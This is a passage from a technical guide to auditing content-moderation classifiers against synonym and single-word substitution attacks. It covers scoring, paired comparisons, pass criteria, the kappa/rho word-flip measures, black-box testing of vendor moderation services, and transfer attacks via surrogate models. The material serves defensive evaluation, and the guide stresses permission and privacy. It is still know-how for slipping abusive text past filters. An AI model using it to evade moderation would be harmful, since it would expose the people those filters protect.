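$\text{Con}$, the confusion score, is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it did not. $\text{Sem}$ is a semantic similarity score from 0 to 1 that comes from BLEURT, a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences. $\text{Char}$ compares the spelling:

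$$\text{Char}(x, x^*) = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(x, x^*)}{\max(|x|, |x^*|)},$$

where $\text{lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and $|x|$ is the length of $x$ in characters. An attack's overall score is the average over all the texts attacked, with zero for each failure.

For example, "Our waitress was an idiot and the soup was cold" has 47 characters, and changing "an idiot" to "a fool" takes 5 edits. The character score is 1 − 5/47, or 0.89. If the filter changes its decision and BLEURT gives 0.80, the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.89 = 0.71.

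BODEGA gives every successful rewording partial credit for its similarity to the original text. Przybyła and colleagues chose this design because they saw no good way to set a fixed similarity threshold. They ask how many words an attacker could swap in a real news article before it loses credibility, and the answer surely varies between tasks. A threshold would also give full credit to a text just above it and none to one just below.

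A score that multiplies several factors can hide which one was weak. On hyperpartisan news, averaged over four classifiers, BAE scored 0.36 and TextFooler 0.34. But BAE changed 60% of the decisions with a semantic score of 0.61, while TextFooler changed 77% with a semantic score of 0.46. Przybyła and colleagues publish the separate factors, and an auditor should do the same.

The character score also suits synonyms poorly, because they often share few letters. Replacing "an idiot" with "an amateur" removes the insult but scores 0.86, almost the same as replacing it with "a fool". A high overall score doesn't guarantee validity either. Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring examples that BERT-ATTACK produced against a BiLSTM classifier in each task. In rumour detection, 8 of the 20 had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply, compared with 1 of 20 in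 hyperpartisan news. The score is useful for comparing an attack with published results, but it can't replace the valid success rate in an audit.

### Comparing two filters

Suppose the site wants to replace its filter. The auditor finds 400 forbidden reviews that both the current and the new filter catch, attacks each filter separately, and has judges read every flip. "Fooled" below means the attack found a valid example.

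| | New filter fooled | New filter not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Current filter fooled | 31 | 33 |
| Current filter not fooled | 15 | 321 |

The valid success rate is 16% for the current filter (64 of 400) and 11.5% for the new one (46 of 400). If the auditor treated these as results from two unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the difference of 4.5 points would run from −0.3 to 9.3, and the new filter might be no better. A paired comparison uses the fact that both filters faced the same reviews. Only the 33 and 15 reviews on which they differ affect the difference, and with $b = 33$, $c = 15$ and $n = 400$ the standard error is

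$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.017.$$

The interval becomes 1.1 to 7.9 points, fairly good evidence that the new filter resists this attack better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision "free" because the auditor needs no extra texts. For small samples, Arawjo uses Bonett and Price's variant of this interval.

Pairing doesn't make a comparison fair unless both attacks get the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods, but the first had 392 tries per request and the second had one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The judge must also make each kind of mistake at the same rate for both filters. In another of the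 paper's examples, two systems both fail 50% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

Detecting small differences between low failure rates requires large samples. Kaur calculates that an auditor using an unpaired test would need about 4,670 texts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. By the same calculation, detecting a fall from 16% to 8% would take only about 255 texts per model.

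### Results by class, length and language

An overall rate can hide large differences between kinds of text. Suppose 300 of the 450 reviews in the invented audit are short and 150 are long.

| | Attacked | Flipped | Judged | Accepted | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | 300 | 120 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20% |
| Long reviews | 150 | 60 (40%) | 40 | 8 (20%) | 8% |

The raw success rates are identical, but far more of the short rewordings are valid. If 90% of the forbidden reviews that the filter normally catches are short, the site should expect a rate closer to 19% than 16%. The auditor should also check how many attacks on long reviews ran out of queries, since longer texts require more queries.

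Pooling classes can also mislead. In BODEGA's propaganda data, 29% of the sentences contain propaganda, so a pooled success rate mostly describes attacks on sentences without it. Pooling languages can hide a serious weakness in a language with few reviews when the English sample is large. A site that accepts several languages needs enough texts in each, and judges who read that language well.

Small groups have wide intervals, however. The 8% rate for long reviews has an interval of roughly 3% to 13%. Checking many groups also makes chance findings more likely. With ten independent groups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval misses its true rate. The auditor should choose the most important groups before the test and treat any other pattern as a reason to test further.

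### Pass criteria

An absolute criterion compares the filter with a fixed figure. For example, the site might require the 95% interval for the share of forbidden reviews caught under attack, counting only valid examples, to start at 70% or above. The invented audit meets this criterion because its interval starts at about 71%. A relative criterion compares two filters. The site might accept a replacement only if its valid success rate is lower than the current filter's and the paired 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The new filter in the comparison above would pass.

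The site should write the criterion down before the run, because a small change in wording can reverse the verdict. If the required figure were 75% instead of 70%, the filter would pass if the criterion applied to the estimate of 75.6%, but fail if it applied to the lower end of the interval. Someone who had already seen the results could pick whichever version suited them. Kaur also recommends registering the decision criteria, the sampling plan and the rates to be detected in advance.

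A site that uses only a relative criterion can approve a poor filter because the old one was worse, while a site that uses only an absolute criterion can reject a real improvement and leave the worse filter running. When replacing a live filter, a site can reasonably use the relative criterion to choose between the two filters and the absolute criterion to decide whether to let either run without staff.

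There appears to be no accepted numerical limit on how often a review or news classifier may fail under a synonym attack. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, excludes both adversarial testing and the interpretation of results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) offers better ways to estimate a model's accuracy and the difficulty of test items, but the site still has to decide what accuracy is enough. The 70% in the example is therefore only an illustration, and a real site would have to work out its own figure from the harm a missed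 review would do to it.

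## Finding single words that flip many decisions

An attack success rate measures how often a classifier fails, but repairing the classifier also requires knowing which words influence its decisions too strongly. In July 2025, the journal *Expert Systems* published a method by Xu and colleagues for finding such words. The method relies on a single-word attack that Xu had already proposed in his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*.

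The idea came from examining ordinary attacks with no limit on how many words they could change. Xu and colleagues ran three such attacks against BERT and counted the successful attempts that changed only one word.

| Attack | Success on AG News | Of these, one word changed | Success on film-review sentences | Of these, one word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
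| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

The same words also kept appearing in the attacks. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made BERT label business stories as technology news. If one word can change the label of many texts, an auditor can search for such words directly instead of attacking each text separately.

### Kappa and rho

Xu and colleagues measure a word's power with κ (kappa), the share of correctly classified texts that the word can flip. To test whether "Linux" can flip a five-word headline, the tester substitutes it for each word in turn and submits all five versions. If the classifier gets at least one wrong, "Linux" can flip the headline.

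A second measure, ρ (rho), describes the whole classifier. It is the share of all text-word pairs in which the word can't flip the text at any position. An invented news classifier with three texts and a vocabulary of four words shows how the two measures are related. In the table, 1 means that the word can flip the text.

| Text and correct label | "Linux" | "online" | "goal" | "Thursday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
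| "Bank shares rise after merger" (business) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Striker scores twice in final" (sports) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Minister resigns over budget vote" (world) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| κ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Four of the 12 pairs produce a flip and eight do not, so ρ is 8/12, or 67%. The average κ is (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4 = 1/3, so ρ and the average κ add up to 1.

This holds for any classifier. Let $A_{ij}$ be the entry for text $i$ and word $j$, $n$ the number of texts and $|V|$ the number of words in the vocabulary. Then

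$$\rho = \frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{i,j}(1 - A_{ij}) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} A_{ij}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j}\kappa(w_j).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the average of one column, which is that word's κ. So ρ is 1 minus the mean κ.

Both measures count only replacements, but the "online" examples were insertions. A word that flips decisions when inserted into a sentence may therefore have a lower κ than its success in attacks would suggest.

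### The gradient estimate

Filling in the real table takes a lot of computing. An average AG News item has 43 words, and BERT's vocabulary has about 20,000 entries once punctuation and word fragments are left out. That makes about 860,000 versions of each item. On one Nvidia V100 processor, the exact calculation took Xu and colleagues 197 hours for AG News and 115 hours for the film-review sentences.

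Their shortcut predicts which replacements are likely to work and submits only those. It first hides the word at position $k$ behind a blank marker, giving a text $s_k$. The program runs the classifier on $s_k$ and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of the correct label $y$ would change if the marker's embedding moved in any direction. For every word $w$ in the vocabulary, it then estimates the log-probability with $w$ in the gap:

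$$u_w^{(k)} = \log f(y \mid s_k) + \left\langle \nabla \log f(y \mid s_k),\; e_w - e_{\text{blank}} \right\rangle,$$

where $e_w$ and $e_{\text{blank}}$ are the embeddings of the word and the marker, and the angle brackets denote an inner product.

Suppose the classifier gives the business headline with "merger" hidden a 0.82 probability of being business news, a log-probability of −0.20. If the inner product for "Linux" is −1.50, the estimated log-probability with "Linux" is −1.70, or a probability of about 0.18, so the program will try "Linux" early. The slow step is running the classifier forwards and backwards, which the program does once per position, or 43 times for an average news item. It then ranks all 860,000 candidates by simple multiplication.

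The formula approximates the classifier's response with a straight line, so the program checks the candidates on the classifier itself, starting with the lowest estimates. By default, after 512 consecutive failures it switches to words that have already flipped many other texts of the same class, trying each at its most promising position, and stops after another 512 consecutive failures. A text that no word can flip therefore takes 1,024 checks.

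The program counts a flip only if the classifier changed its decision, and it counts every replacement it skipped as causing no flip. For the texts it used, its κ is therefore a lower bound and its ρ an upper bound. For AG News, the exact ρ was 90.9% and the estimate was 91.5%. The gap was wider for film reviews, where the exact ρ was 83.8% and the estimate was 86.4%. If both film-review figures come from the same texts, the estimate missed about a sixth of the flips.

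The bound matters if a site wants to use ρ as a pass criterion. A classifier fails if its estimate is below the required figure, but it may also fail if its estimate is slightly above, because the exact value may be lower.

### Testing with the 50 strongest words

SP-Attack turns the ranking into a test. It takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ and tries them at every position in a new text, which gives 2,150 possible versions of a 43-word news item. It submits versions from this pool until it has 50 that change the decision or has tried them all. From the successes, it returns the altered text $x'$ with the highest value of

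$$3\cos\big(H(x'), H(x)\big) - 20\,\frac{\text{PPL}(x')}{\text{PPL}(x)}.$$

$H$ is the vector that the Universal Sentence Encoder gives a text. PPL is perplexity, a measure of fluency that is lower when a language model assigns the wording a higher probability. These weights make the score far more sensitive to fluency than to similarity. A 10% rise in perplexity lowers the score by 2 points, while a drop in similarity from 1.0 to 0.8 lowers it by only 0.6. Separately from this score, the study counts an attack as successful only if the similarity is above 0.8.

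The results for BERT on four datasets include the success rate of CLARE, the strongest of the three multi-word attacks. All ρ values in this table are estimates.

| Texts | ρ, training texts | ρ, test texts | SP-Attack success | CLARE success | CLARE success with one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.5% | 90.1% | 82.7% | 84.4% | 32.6% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 86.4% | 77.2% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 59.6% |
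| Sentiment sentences (SST2) | 74.7% | 76.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 57.6% |
| Hate speech | 72.6% | 71.4% | 92.1% | 83.6% | 49.0% |

SP-Attack does about as well with one word as CLARE does with several. But SP-Attack used the classifier's internals to choose its words, while CLARE uses only the outputs, so the table doesn't show that SP-Attack has the better search. It also doesn't show that one *synonym* is enough, because SP-Attack may put any of its 50 words anywhere.

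In the film-review row, BERT looks 9 points more robust on its training texts than on the test texts, so an auditor should compute ρ on texts that the classifier has not seen.

Once SP-Attack had its list, it needed 470 queries per text on film-review sentences, while CLARE needed 1,460. Drawing up the list, however, took 12,242 queries for each text used in the estimate. With 1,000 texts, that is about 12 million queries, so at a saving of 990 per attack, the list saves queries overall only after some 12,400 attacks. A site that runs its own model may not mind, since the queries use only its own computing time. But Larkspoon's scope statement forbids practising on the filter before the test, which includes drawing up the list. Larkspoon should run SP-Attack as a separate diagnostic test and keep its results out of the main success rate.

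### Why a high rho and a high success rate can go together

On AG News, the exact ρ is 90.9%, yet SP-Attack has a success rate of 82.7%. Both can be high because ρ measures the share of the vocabulary that the average text withstands, while an attacker needs only one word that flips the text. A ρ of 90.9% still leaves about 1,800 of 20,000 words that can flip the average text. For film reviews, where ρ is 83.8% and the success rate is 93.5%, the average is over 3,200 words. In the small example above, ρ is 67%, but every headline has at least one word that flips it, so an attacker who could try all four words would succeed every time.

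SP-Attack has almost the same success rate on AG News and SST2 (82.7% and 82.1%), but ρ is 91.5% on one and 74.7% on the other. The success rate counts a text with one dangerous word the same as a text with thousands. It matters most for a site that fears attackers who will search for a dangerous word. ρ is a better measure of how much of the vocabulary is dangerous, and a repair that shortens the list of dangerous words may raise ρ well before it stops a determined attacker.

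### What kappa leaves out

κ takes no account of meaning or fluency. On the film reviews, most of the ten words with the highest κ were negative ones such as "never". Putting "never" in place of "always" in "The jokes are always funny" turns praise into a complaint, and a classifier that changes its label is right to do so. κ still records a flip. Annotators did judge that most of SP-Attack's final texts kept their label, but those texts had passed a similarity check that κ doesn't include.

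Each replacement also removes a word. If "Thursday" replaces "delightful" in a short review, the classifier may change its decision because the praise is gone, and almost any other replacement would have had the same effect. This probably helps explain why 95% of the vocabulary could flip at least 6.5% of the AG News texts and 12.4% of the film reviews. A κ of 13% on film reviews is therefore unremarkable, and the auditor should look for words with a κ far above the typical value.

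A synonym audit needs a narrower definition of κ. The auditor can count only replacements in which $w$ is a permitted synonym of the original word, and divide by the number of texts that contain a word $w$ may replace. If "pleasant" could replace a word in 200 reviews and flips the decision on 30 of them, its restricted κ is 15%. Human judges would still have to check those 30 reviews.

The gradient estimate also requires white-box access, so it suits a site that owns its model. But Xu and colleagues describe an insider who calculates the most powerful words and leaks them to outsiders, who could then attack the classifier by submitting texts to it, without seeing its internals. An auditor should give the word list to the people repairing the classifier and leave it out of any published report.

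### A misreported figure

MIT's news article about the research overstates how dominant the strongest words are. According to Chandler, one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary could account for "almost half of all these reversals" in some applications. The paper instead reports that the top 0.1% of words can flip "as much as" 38.7% of the AG News texts and 49.4% of the film reviews, which are shares of the texts rather than of all flips.

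The exact values of ρ rule out the news article's version, at least if "reversals" means text-word pairs that produce a flip. On the film reviews, 16.2% of pairs produce one. The top 0.1% of words appear in only 0.1% of pairs, so even if each of them flipped every text, they would account for at most 0.1/16.2, or about 0.6%, of the flips. On AG News they would account for at most about 1.1%. Thousands of weaker words produce nearly all the other flips, so a site that blocked the top 20 or 30 words would leave most of the weakness in place.

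The paper's wording is also slightly confusing. "As much as 38.7%" suggests a maximum, but the paper elsewhere gives "Linux" a κ of 49% on AG News. The 38.7% is more likely the minimum κ for a word in the top 0.1%.

Chandler also quotes Veeramachaneni, the senior author, as saying that the change was "most of the time" a single word. In the comparison of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, that is true of BAE and CLARE on film reviews, but of none of the three on AG News.

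### Tracing a word to the training data

A ranked list is most useful to an auditor who can also search the training data. Seven of the ten strongest words on AG News relate to technology. A classifier can reasonably associate "Linux" with technology news, but that one word shouldn't outweigh everything else in a sports report. Xu and colleagues deleted each of the ten words from training texts that contained it. Accuracy on AG News hardly changed, so the classifier could recognise those texts from their other words. Yet "Linux" can override the rest of a text, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a superficial correlation.

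Deleting the word lowered accuracy more on the film reviews, as one would expect when the words are negatives, but accuracy stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. The deletion test therefore helps separate words that carry the meaning from words that merely accompany a label.

Some words on a list should not influence the decision. In an example from *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), a sentiment classifier treats "free" as negative because it appears often in negative book reviews. People can usually spot such cases. For *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), two annotators sorted words from film reviews, Kindle reviews and toxic comments into genuine and spurious signals, and agreed on 96% of them. They differed mainly over slang and abbreviations. The same paper suggests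 labelling a small set by hand and training a second classifier to sort the rest, which would help with a list of thousands of words.

Suppose Larkspoon computes κ on abusive reviews only, counting a flip when the abuse score falls below 0.80, and finds that "brunch" can flip 35% of them, while a typical word flips 5%. In the training data, "brunch" appears in 240 of 8,000 acceptable reviews (3%) and 6 of 2,000 abusive ones (0.3%). The counts differ by a factor of 40 partly because there are four times as many acceptable reviews, but the tenfold difference in rates is still a good reason to read the reviews. The auditor might find that the abusive examples came mostly from late-night bars, so the classifier was trained on almost no examples of people insulting waiters in the morning. Larkspoon would then know to collect more abusive reviews of morning service.

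A word can also rank high without any such imbalance. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that spurious correlations can pull unrelated words together in a classifier's embedding space, and uses this to detect suspect words. If "brunch" were evenly spread across the two classes, the auditor could look up its nearest neighbours in the trained model and run the same count on those. An imbalance in the counts is only circumstantial evidence. To confirm that it is the cause, Larkspoon would have to add the missing reviews, retrain the filter and see whether the κ of "brunch" falls.

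## Testing a live service from outside

Larkspoon owns the filter, so it can rank words by κ and search the training data, but an outside auditor can't do either. An auditor who tests the filter through Larkspoon's review form sees only whether each review appears on the site, perhaps hours later, and gets no gradients or scores. The auditor also can't tell whether software or a moderator made the decision, or whether the filter changed overnight.

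### The vendor's interface and the platform

Many sites buy their classifier scores from a vendor, so an outsider can often test the vendor's interface instead of the site. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) explains that the vendor returns confidence scores for categories such as hate or harassment, and the site chooses the threshold and the response, which can range from automatic deletion to review by a moderator.

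Testing the vendor's service directly is far quicker than testing it through a review form. An attack on 300 reviews with a budget of 500 queries each needs up to 150,000 queries. When Hartmann and colleagues ran their tests, Perspective allowed one query per second, so 150,000 queries would take about 42 hours. Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls, or $60 for the same number. Sending them through a review form that accepts five submissions a day from one account would take about 82 years.

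A vendor's scores don't determine what a site will do, because each site sets its own threshold. An auditor who tests a vendor should therefore publish results at several thresholds, so that each client can find the results for the one it uses.

Testing the platform covers the whole process, but the results are harder to interpret. Ten versions of one review from the same account look like spam, so the site may reject the tenth whatever its wording. With the site's cooperation, the auditor could set up 200 similar test accounts and submit one review from each, using the original wording for half and the altered wording for the rest. If the site accepts 4% of the originals and 22% of the altered versions, the rewording raises the acceptance rate by about 18 percentage points, including any effect of moderators and account signals.

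Unannounced updates are a problem at both levels. In the documentation that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, only Google and OpenAI gave a date for their models. To check for updates, the auditor can pick about 50 texts that score near the threshold and resubmit them unchanged every day. If their scores move, the vendor has probably changed something, and the auditor should not pool results from before and after the change.

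### An audit of five moderation services

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Jigsaw's Perspective. Their first experiment measured how often each service flagged acceptable texts and missed hateful ones on four existing datasets. The table gives the results for two of these datasets. Civil Comments contains readers' comments from news sites. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and its hateful texts mostly avoid slurs.

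| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: acceptable texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

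One of the paper's figures for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably wrong. Half the ToxiGen texts are hateful, so OpenAI's two error rates imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. An accuracy of 70.3% would mean OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful texts. The other four services' error rates match their reported accuracy on this dataset.

Perspective's miss rate on ToxiGen depended heavily on the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts, but its AUC was 0.829, so a randomly chosen hateful text had about an 83% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen acceptable one. A site could have caught many more hateful texts by lowering its threshold, but it would also have flagged more acceptable ones. The AUC also varied with the dataset. Jigsaw reported 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published,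 but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets.

Averages also hid large differences between the groups the texts were about. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were acceptable.

The second experiment is the closest to a synonym test. Hartmann and colleagues drew up 34 pairs of neutral words, each pairing a term for a marginalised group with one for the corresponding dominant group, and swapped them in otherwise identical sentences. This gave 25,738 sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 from real posts. For each pair they calculated

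$$d = s(x_{\text{dominant}}) - s(x_{\text{marginalised}}),$$

where $s$ is the service's hate score. If the service treats both groups alike, $d$ is zero. For "gay" the average was −0.24, so using that word instead of its counterpart raised the score by 0.24. A shift of that size would take a harmless comment from 0.60 to 0.84, past Larkspoon's threshold. The effect varied by group and service, and terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than their counterparts. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

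For the third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues took texts that the services had misclassified and estimated how much each word contributed to the score by hiding different combinations of words. This took over a million queries, and two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and Microsoft. Terms for groups were among the words that pushed acceptable texts most strongly towards a hate label, while words with pleasant associations pushed hateful texts the other way. The services therefore tended to remove reclaimed slurs, descriptions of a group and replies to hate speech, and to miss hate that never named its target directly.

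A likely cause is that these words correlate with the hate label in training data. In the dataset of real posts, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral group term were labeled as hate. The services' training data may differ, and vendors disclose little about it. Some of the apparent errors come from mislabeled texts in the datasets. Two of the researchers read a sample of about 2,000 misclassified texts and disagreed with the dataset's label for 2% to 13% of them, depending on the service and the type of error.

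This audit swaps one group for another, which changes what a sentence means but shouldn't change whether it is hateful, whereas a synonym attack aims to preserve the meaning. The audit also takes its swaps from a fixed list and averages their effects, while an attack searches for one rewording that works. Suppose an abusive comment scores 0.84 and has ten possible rewordings, nine of which leave the score unchanged while one lowers it to 0.64. The average drop is only 0.02, but a synonym attack would find the tenth rewording and get the comment past a threshold of 0.80. Low average sensitivity is therefore not evidence that a service resists attack.

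### Rules for what must not change

An outsider often has no reliable labels for the texts. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, doesn't need them because it checks how two outputs relate to each other. The tester states a rule, called a metamorphic relation, and looks for pairs of outputs that break it. Larkspoon's rule might be that replacing a word with an agreed synonym must not move a review across the 0.80 threshold. If two reviews mean the same and the filter posts only one, at least one decision is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. A synonym attack can use the same rule, but it searches for violations instead of trying a fixed set of changes.

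*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied metamorphic testing to moderation software, using eleven rules based on changes that real users make to spelling, words and sentences. Up to 83.9% of the altered texts exposed an error in Google's software, 82.5% in Huawei's and 51% in Baidu's. These are the highest rates for each product, so they don't show how often the product fails overall.

To find out how people evade filters, Wang and colleagues had three annotators read 2,000 messages from existing collections. The annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and thought the writers of 121 of these (8%) had altered the text on purpose to get past a filter. The annotators had to guess the writers' intentions, and the collections may leave out messages that a filter blocked. Still, this is better evidence that people try to evade moderation than one newsroom's impression.

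Wang and colleagues also object to ordinary word-substitution tests because most of the altered texts keep their toxic words and so are unlikely to pass moderation. This is a fair criticism of methods that replace any convenient word. It applies less to attacks like TextFooler, which start with the words that most influence the score, since in an abusive comment those are often the insults. They also cite a study in which 44% of the test cases from leading methods were false alarms, with inconsistent meaning or bad grammar, and this criticism is harder to answer. A metamorphic test is valid only if its rule holds, so human judges still have to confirm that the two texts mean the same thing.

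The invariance tests that Ribeiro and colleagues ran on commercial sentiment models are also metamorphic tests. They are part of CheckList, a method in which the tester lists the abilities a model needs, such as handling names or negation, and writes several kinds of test for each. A directional test makes a change that should push the score one way, or at least not the other. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with obvious labels. The table gives the failure rates for some of the tests.

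| Test | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one place name with another | No change | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Replace one person's name with another | No change | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a clearly negative phrase | Not more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "The food is not poor" and similar sentences | Positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
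| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar sentences | Positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

These results date from November 2019, and a repeat in April 2020 gave similar ones. The models have surely changed since, but the tests are easy to rerun. Auditors should first check how CheckList counts a failure. In its invariance tests, a model fails only if the prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. An audit of Larkspoon's filter also has to count smaller changes, such as an abuse score falling from 0.81 to 0.79, because the filter would then post the review.

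CheckList can help even a team that already tests its model thoroughly. In a session of about five hours, Microsoft's sentiment team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they hadn't known about. But Ribeiro and colleagues say CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security problems. It suits an audit of ordinary rewording, or a first look at a service before a full attack.

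### Direct and transferred attacks

In *TextBugger*, an early demonstration that an attack could work on commercial services, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked ten sentiment models, most of them online services, using only the scores each returned. They succeeded on between 65.7% and 100% of IMDB film reviews. Most of the changes were misspellings and few were synonyms, so these figures aren't success rates for a synonym attack. The services are also long out of date.

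The more lasting finding concerns surrogate models, which are classifiers that the auditor trains or downloads to stand in for the real one. The auditor runs the whole attack on the surrogate, where queries cost almost nothing, and submits only the finished texts to the real service. Li and colleagues did this with three surrogates and compared the results with their direct attacks.

| Target (IMDB reviews) | Success of direct attack | Success of transferred texts |
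|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% | 19.0–25.1% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 24.8–31.4% |
| IBM | 97.1% | 14.5–27.3% |
| Facebook fastText (a downloadable model) | 85.4% | 18.8–25.3% |
| Google | 70.1% | 15.1–27.4% |

An auditor who had tried only transferred texts might have concluded that Amazon's service resisted at least three quarters of attacks, although the direct attack always succeeded. Transferred texts fail more often partly because the attack program stops as soon as the surrogate's decision changes. Suppose the surrogate's score for a negative review falls from 0.93 to 0.48, below its threshold of 0.50, while the real service still scores the altered text at 0.62. One more substitution might change the service's decision too, but the program, which gets no feedback from the service, has already stopped.

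The models also differ in ways that affect transfer. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, examined the effects of architecture, size, word embeddings and tokenization. They then looked for a group of surrogates whose adversarial examples fool almost all other models, and derived word-replacement rules from those examples. The rules can help with diagnosis, because a replacement that fools many different models probably reflects a bias in their shared training data.

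In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise use several surrogates. They repeat the attack with different weights on the surrogates and try to select altered texts that would still fool a slightly different model. They report higher success rates than earlier transfer methods, including on services from Alibaba and Google. They submit several candidates for each text and count a success if any works, so an auditor who uses this approach should report the number of candidates.

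If human judges accept a transferred text as valid and the live service misclassifies it, the service has a real weakness. Apart from sampling error, the share of texts with such an example is therefore a lower bound on the share that a better attack could cause the service to misclassify. A failed transfer is very weak evidence that the service would resist a direct attack. When queries are limited, the auditor can try transferred texts first and use the remaining queries for direct attacks on the texts that the service still classified correctly.

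### Getting more from each query

Another way to save queries is to choose them carefully. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, present BAFA, a method for estimating how much better a model works for one group than for another:

$$\Delta_{\text{AUC}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{group 0}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{group 1}}.$$

BAFA trains two surrogate models that roughly reproduce the scores seen so far. One produces the largest gap between the groups that those scores allow, and the other produces the smallest, so the true gap should lie between the two. BAFA then queries the real model on the texts where the surrogates' scores differ most, since the real scores for those texts should narrow the range fastest.

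To estimate the gap to within 0.02 on news-site comments, BAFA needed an average of 144 queries, while ordinary stratified sampling needed 5,956. This is BAFA's most favourable result, and the audited model was a local one that the researchers had deliberately biased. When they audited GPT-4.1-mini's scores for short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and stratified sampling 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, they needed 148 and 212.

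BAFA measures fairness between groups, not sensitivity to wording, and it needs numerical scores. A similar method could perhaps estimate how often ordinary rewording changes a decision, but that is also an average, so it couldn't replace an attack, which searches for the worst case. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues distinguish auditing, which estimates a property of a system, from red teaming, which looks for the worst behaviour without measuring how common it is. A synonym-attack audit does some of both, because it searches for the worst wording of each text and then estimates the share of texts whose classification can be changed.

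All of these studies tested models or vendors' interfaces, not the posting form of a review or news site. Their failure rates therefore can't show how many altered reviews or comments would be published by a site that also screens posts using moderators and account signals.

### Permission and access to data

An auditor should read the terms of service before sending the first query. A vendor's terms may restrict automated testing or the publication of results, and a platform's terms usually forbid fake accounts and fake reviews. Written permission is the safest basis for testing a platform. It should name the accounts, the dates, the kinds of text, the maximum number of submissions, and someone at the site who can stop the test. The moderators' manager should know about the test, or staff may spend days investigating it as a real attack.

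Even with permission, the auditor should not publish forbidden texts on a live site. A fake review can drive customers away from a real restaurant, and a waiter may read an abusive one before anybody deletes it. The site can instead run the test on a separate copy of the system, or hold back every review from a test account at the last step before publication. If it can do neither, the auditor can test the vendor's interface and apply the site's threshold to the scores.

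Sending real users' reviews to a vendor also shares their personal data. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues warn that audits with many queries can conflict with the EU data protection principle that organisations should use no more personal data than they need. The auditor should remove names and other identifying details before the test, as long as this doesn't change the classifier's decision.

Researchers in the European Union may have another route. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms so that they can study systemic risks. These platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a site like Larkspoon is excluded. Hartmann and colleagues described another gap in early 2025. By their reading, Google had to give researchers access as a very large platform, but Jigsaw did not, even though many sites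 relied on scores from Perspective, which Jigsaw runs.

Data under Article 40 could still be useful to a synonym audit. A researcher could search a platform's past decisions for pairs of comments with the same meaning but different wording, and compare how the platform treated them. But a right to data doesn't include permission to submit altered texts, so a researcher who wants to run an attack should still ask the platform.

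### Disclosing the results

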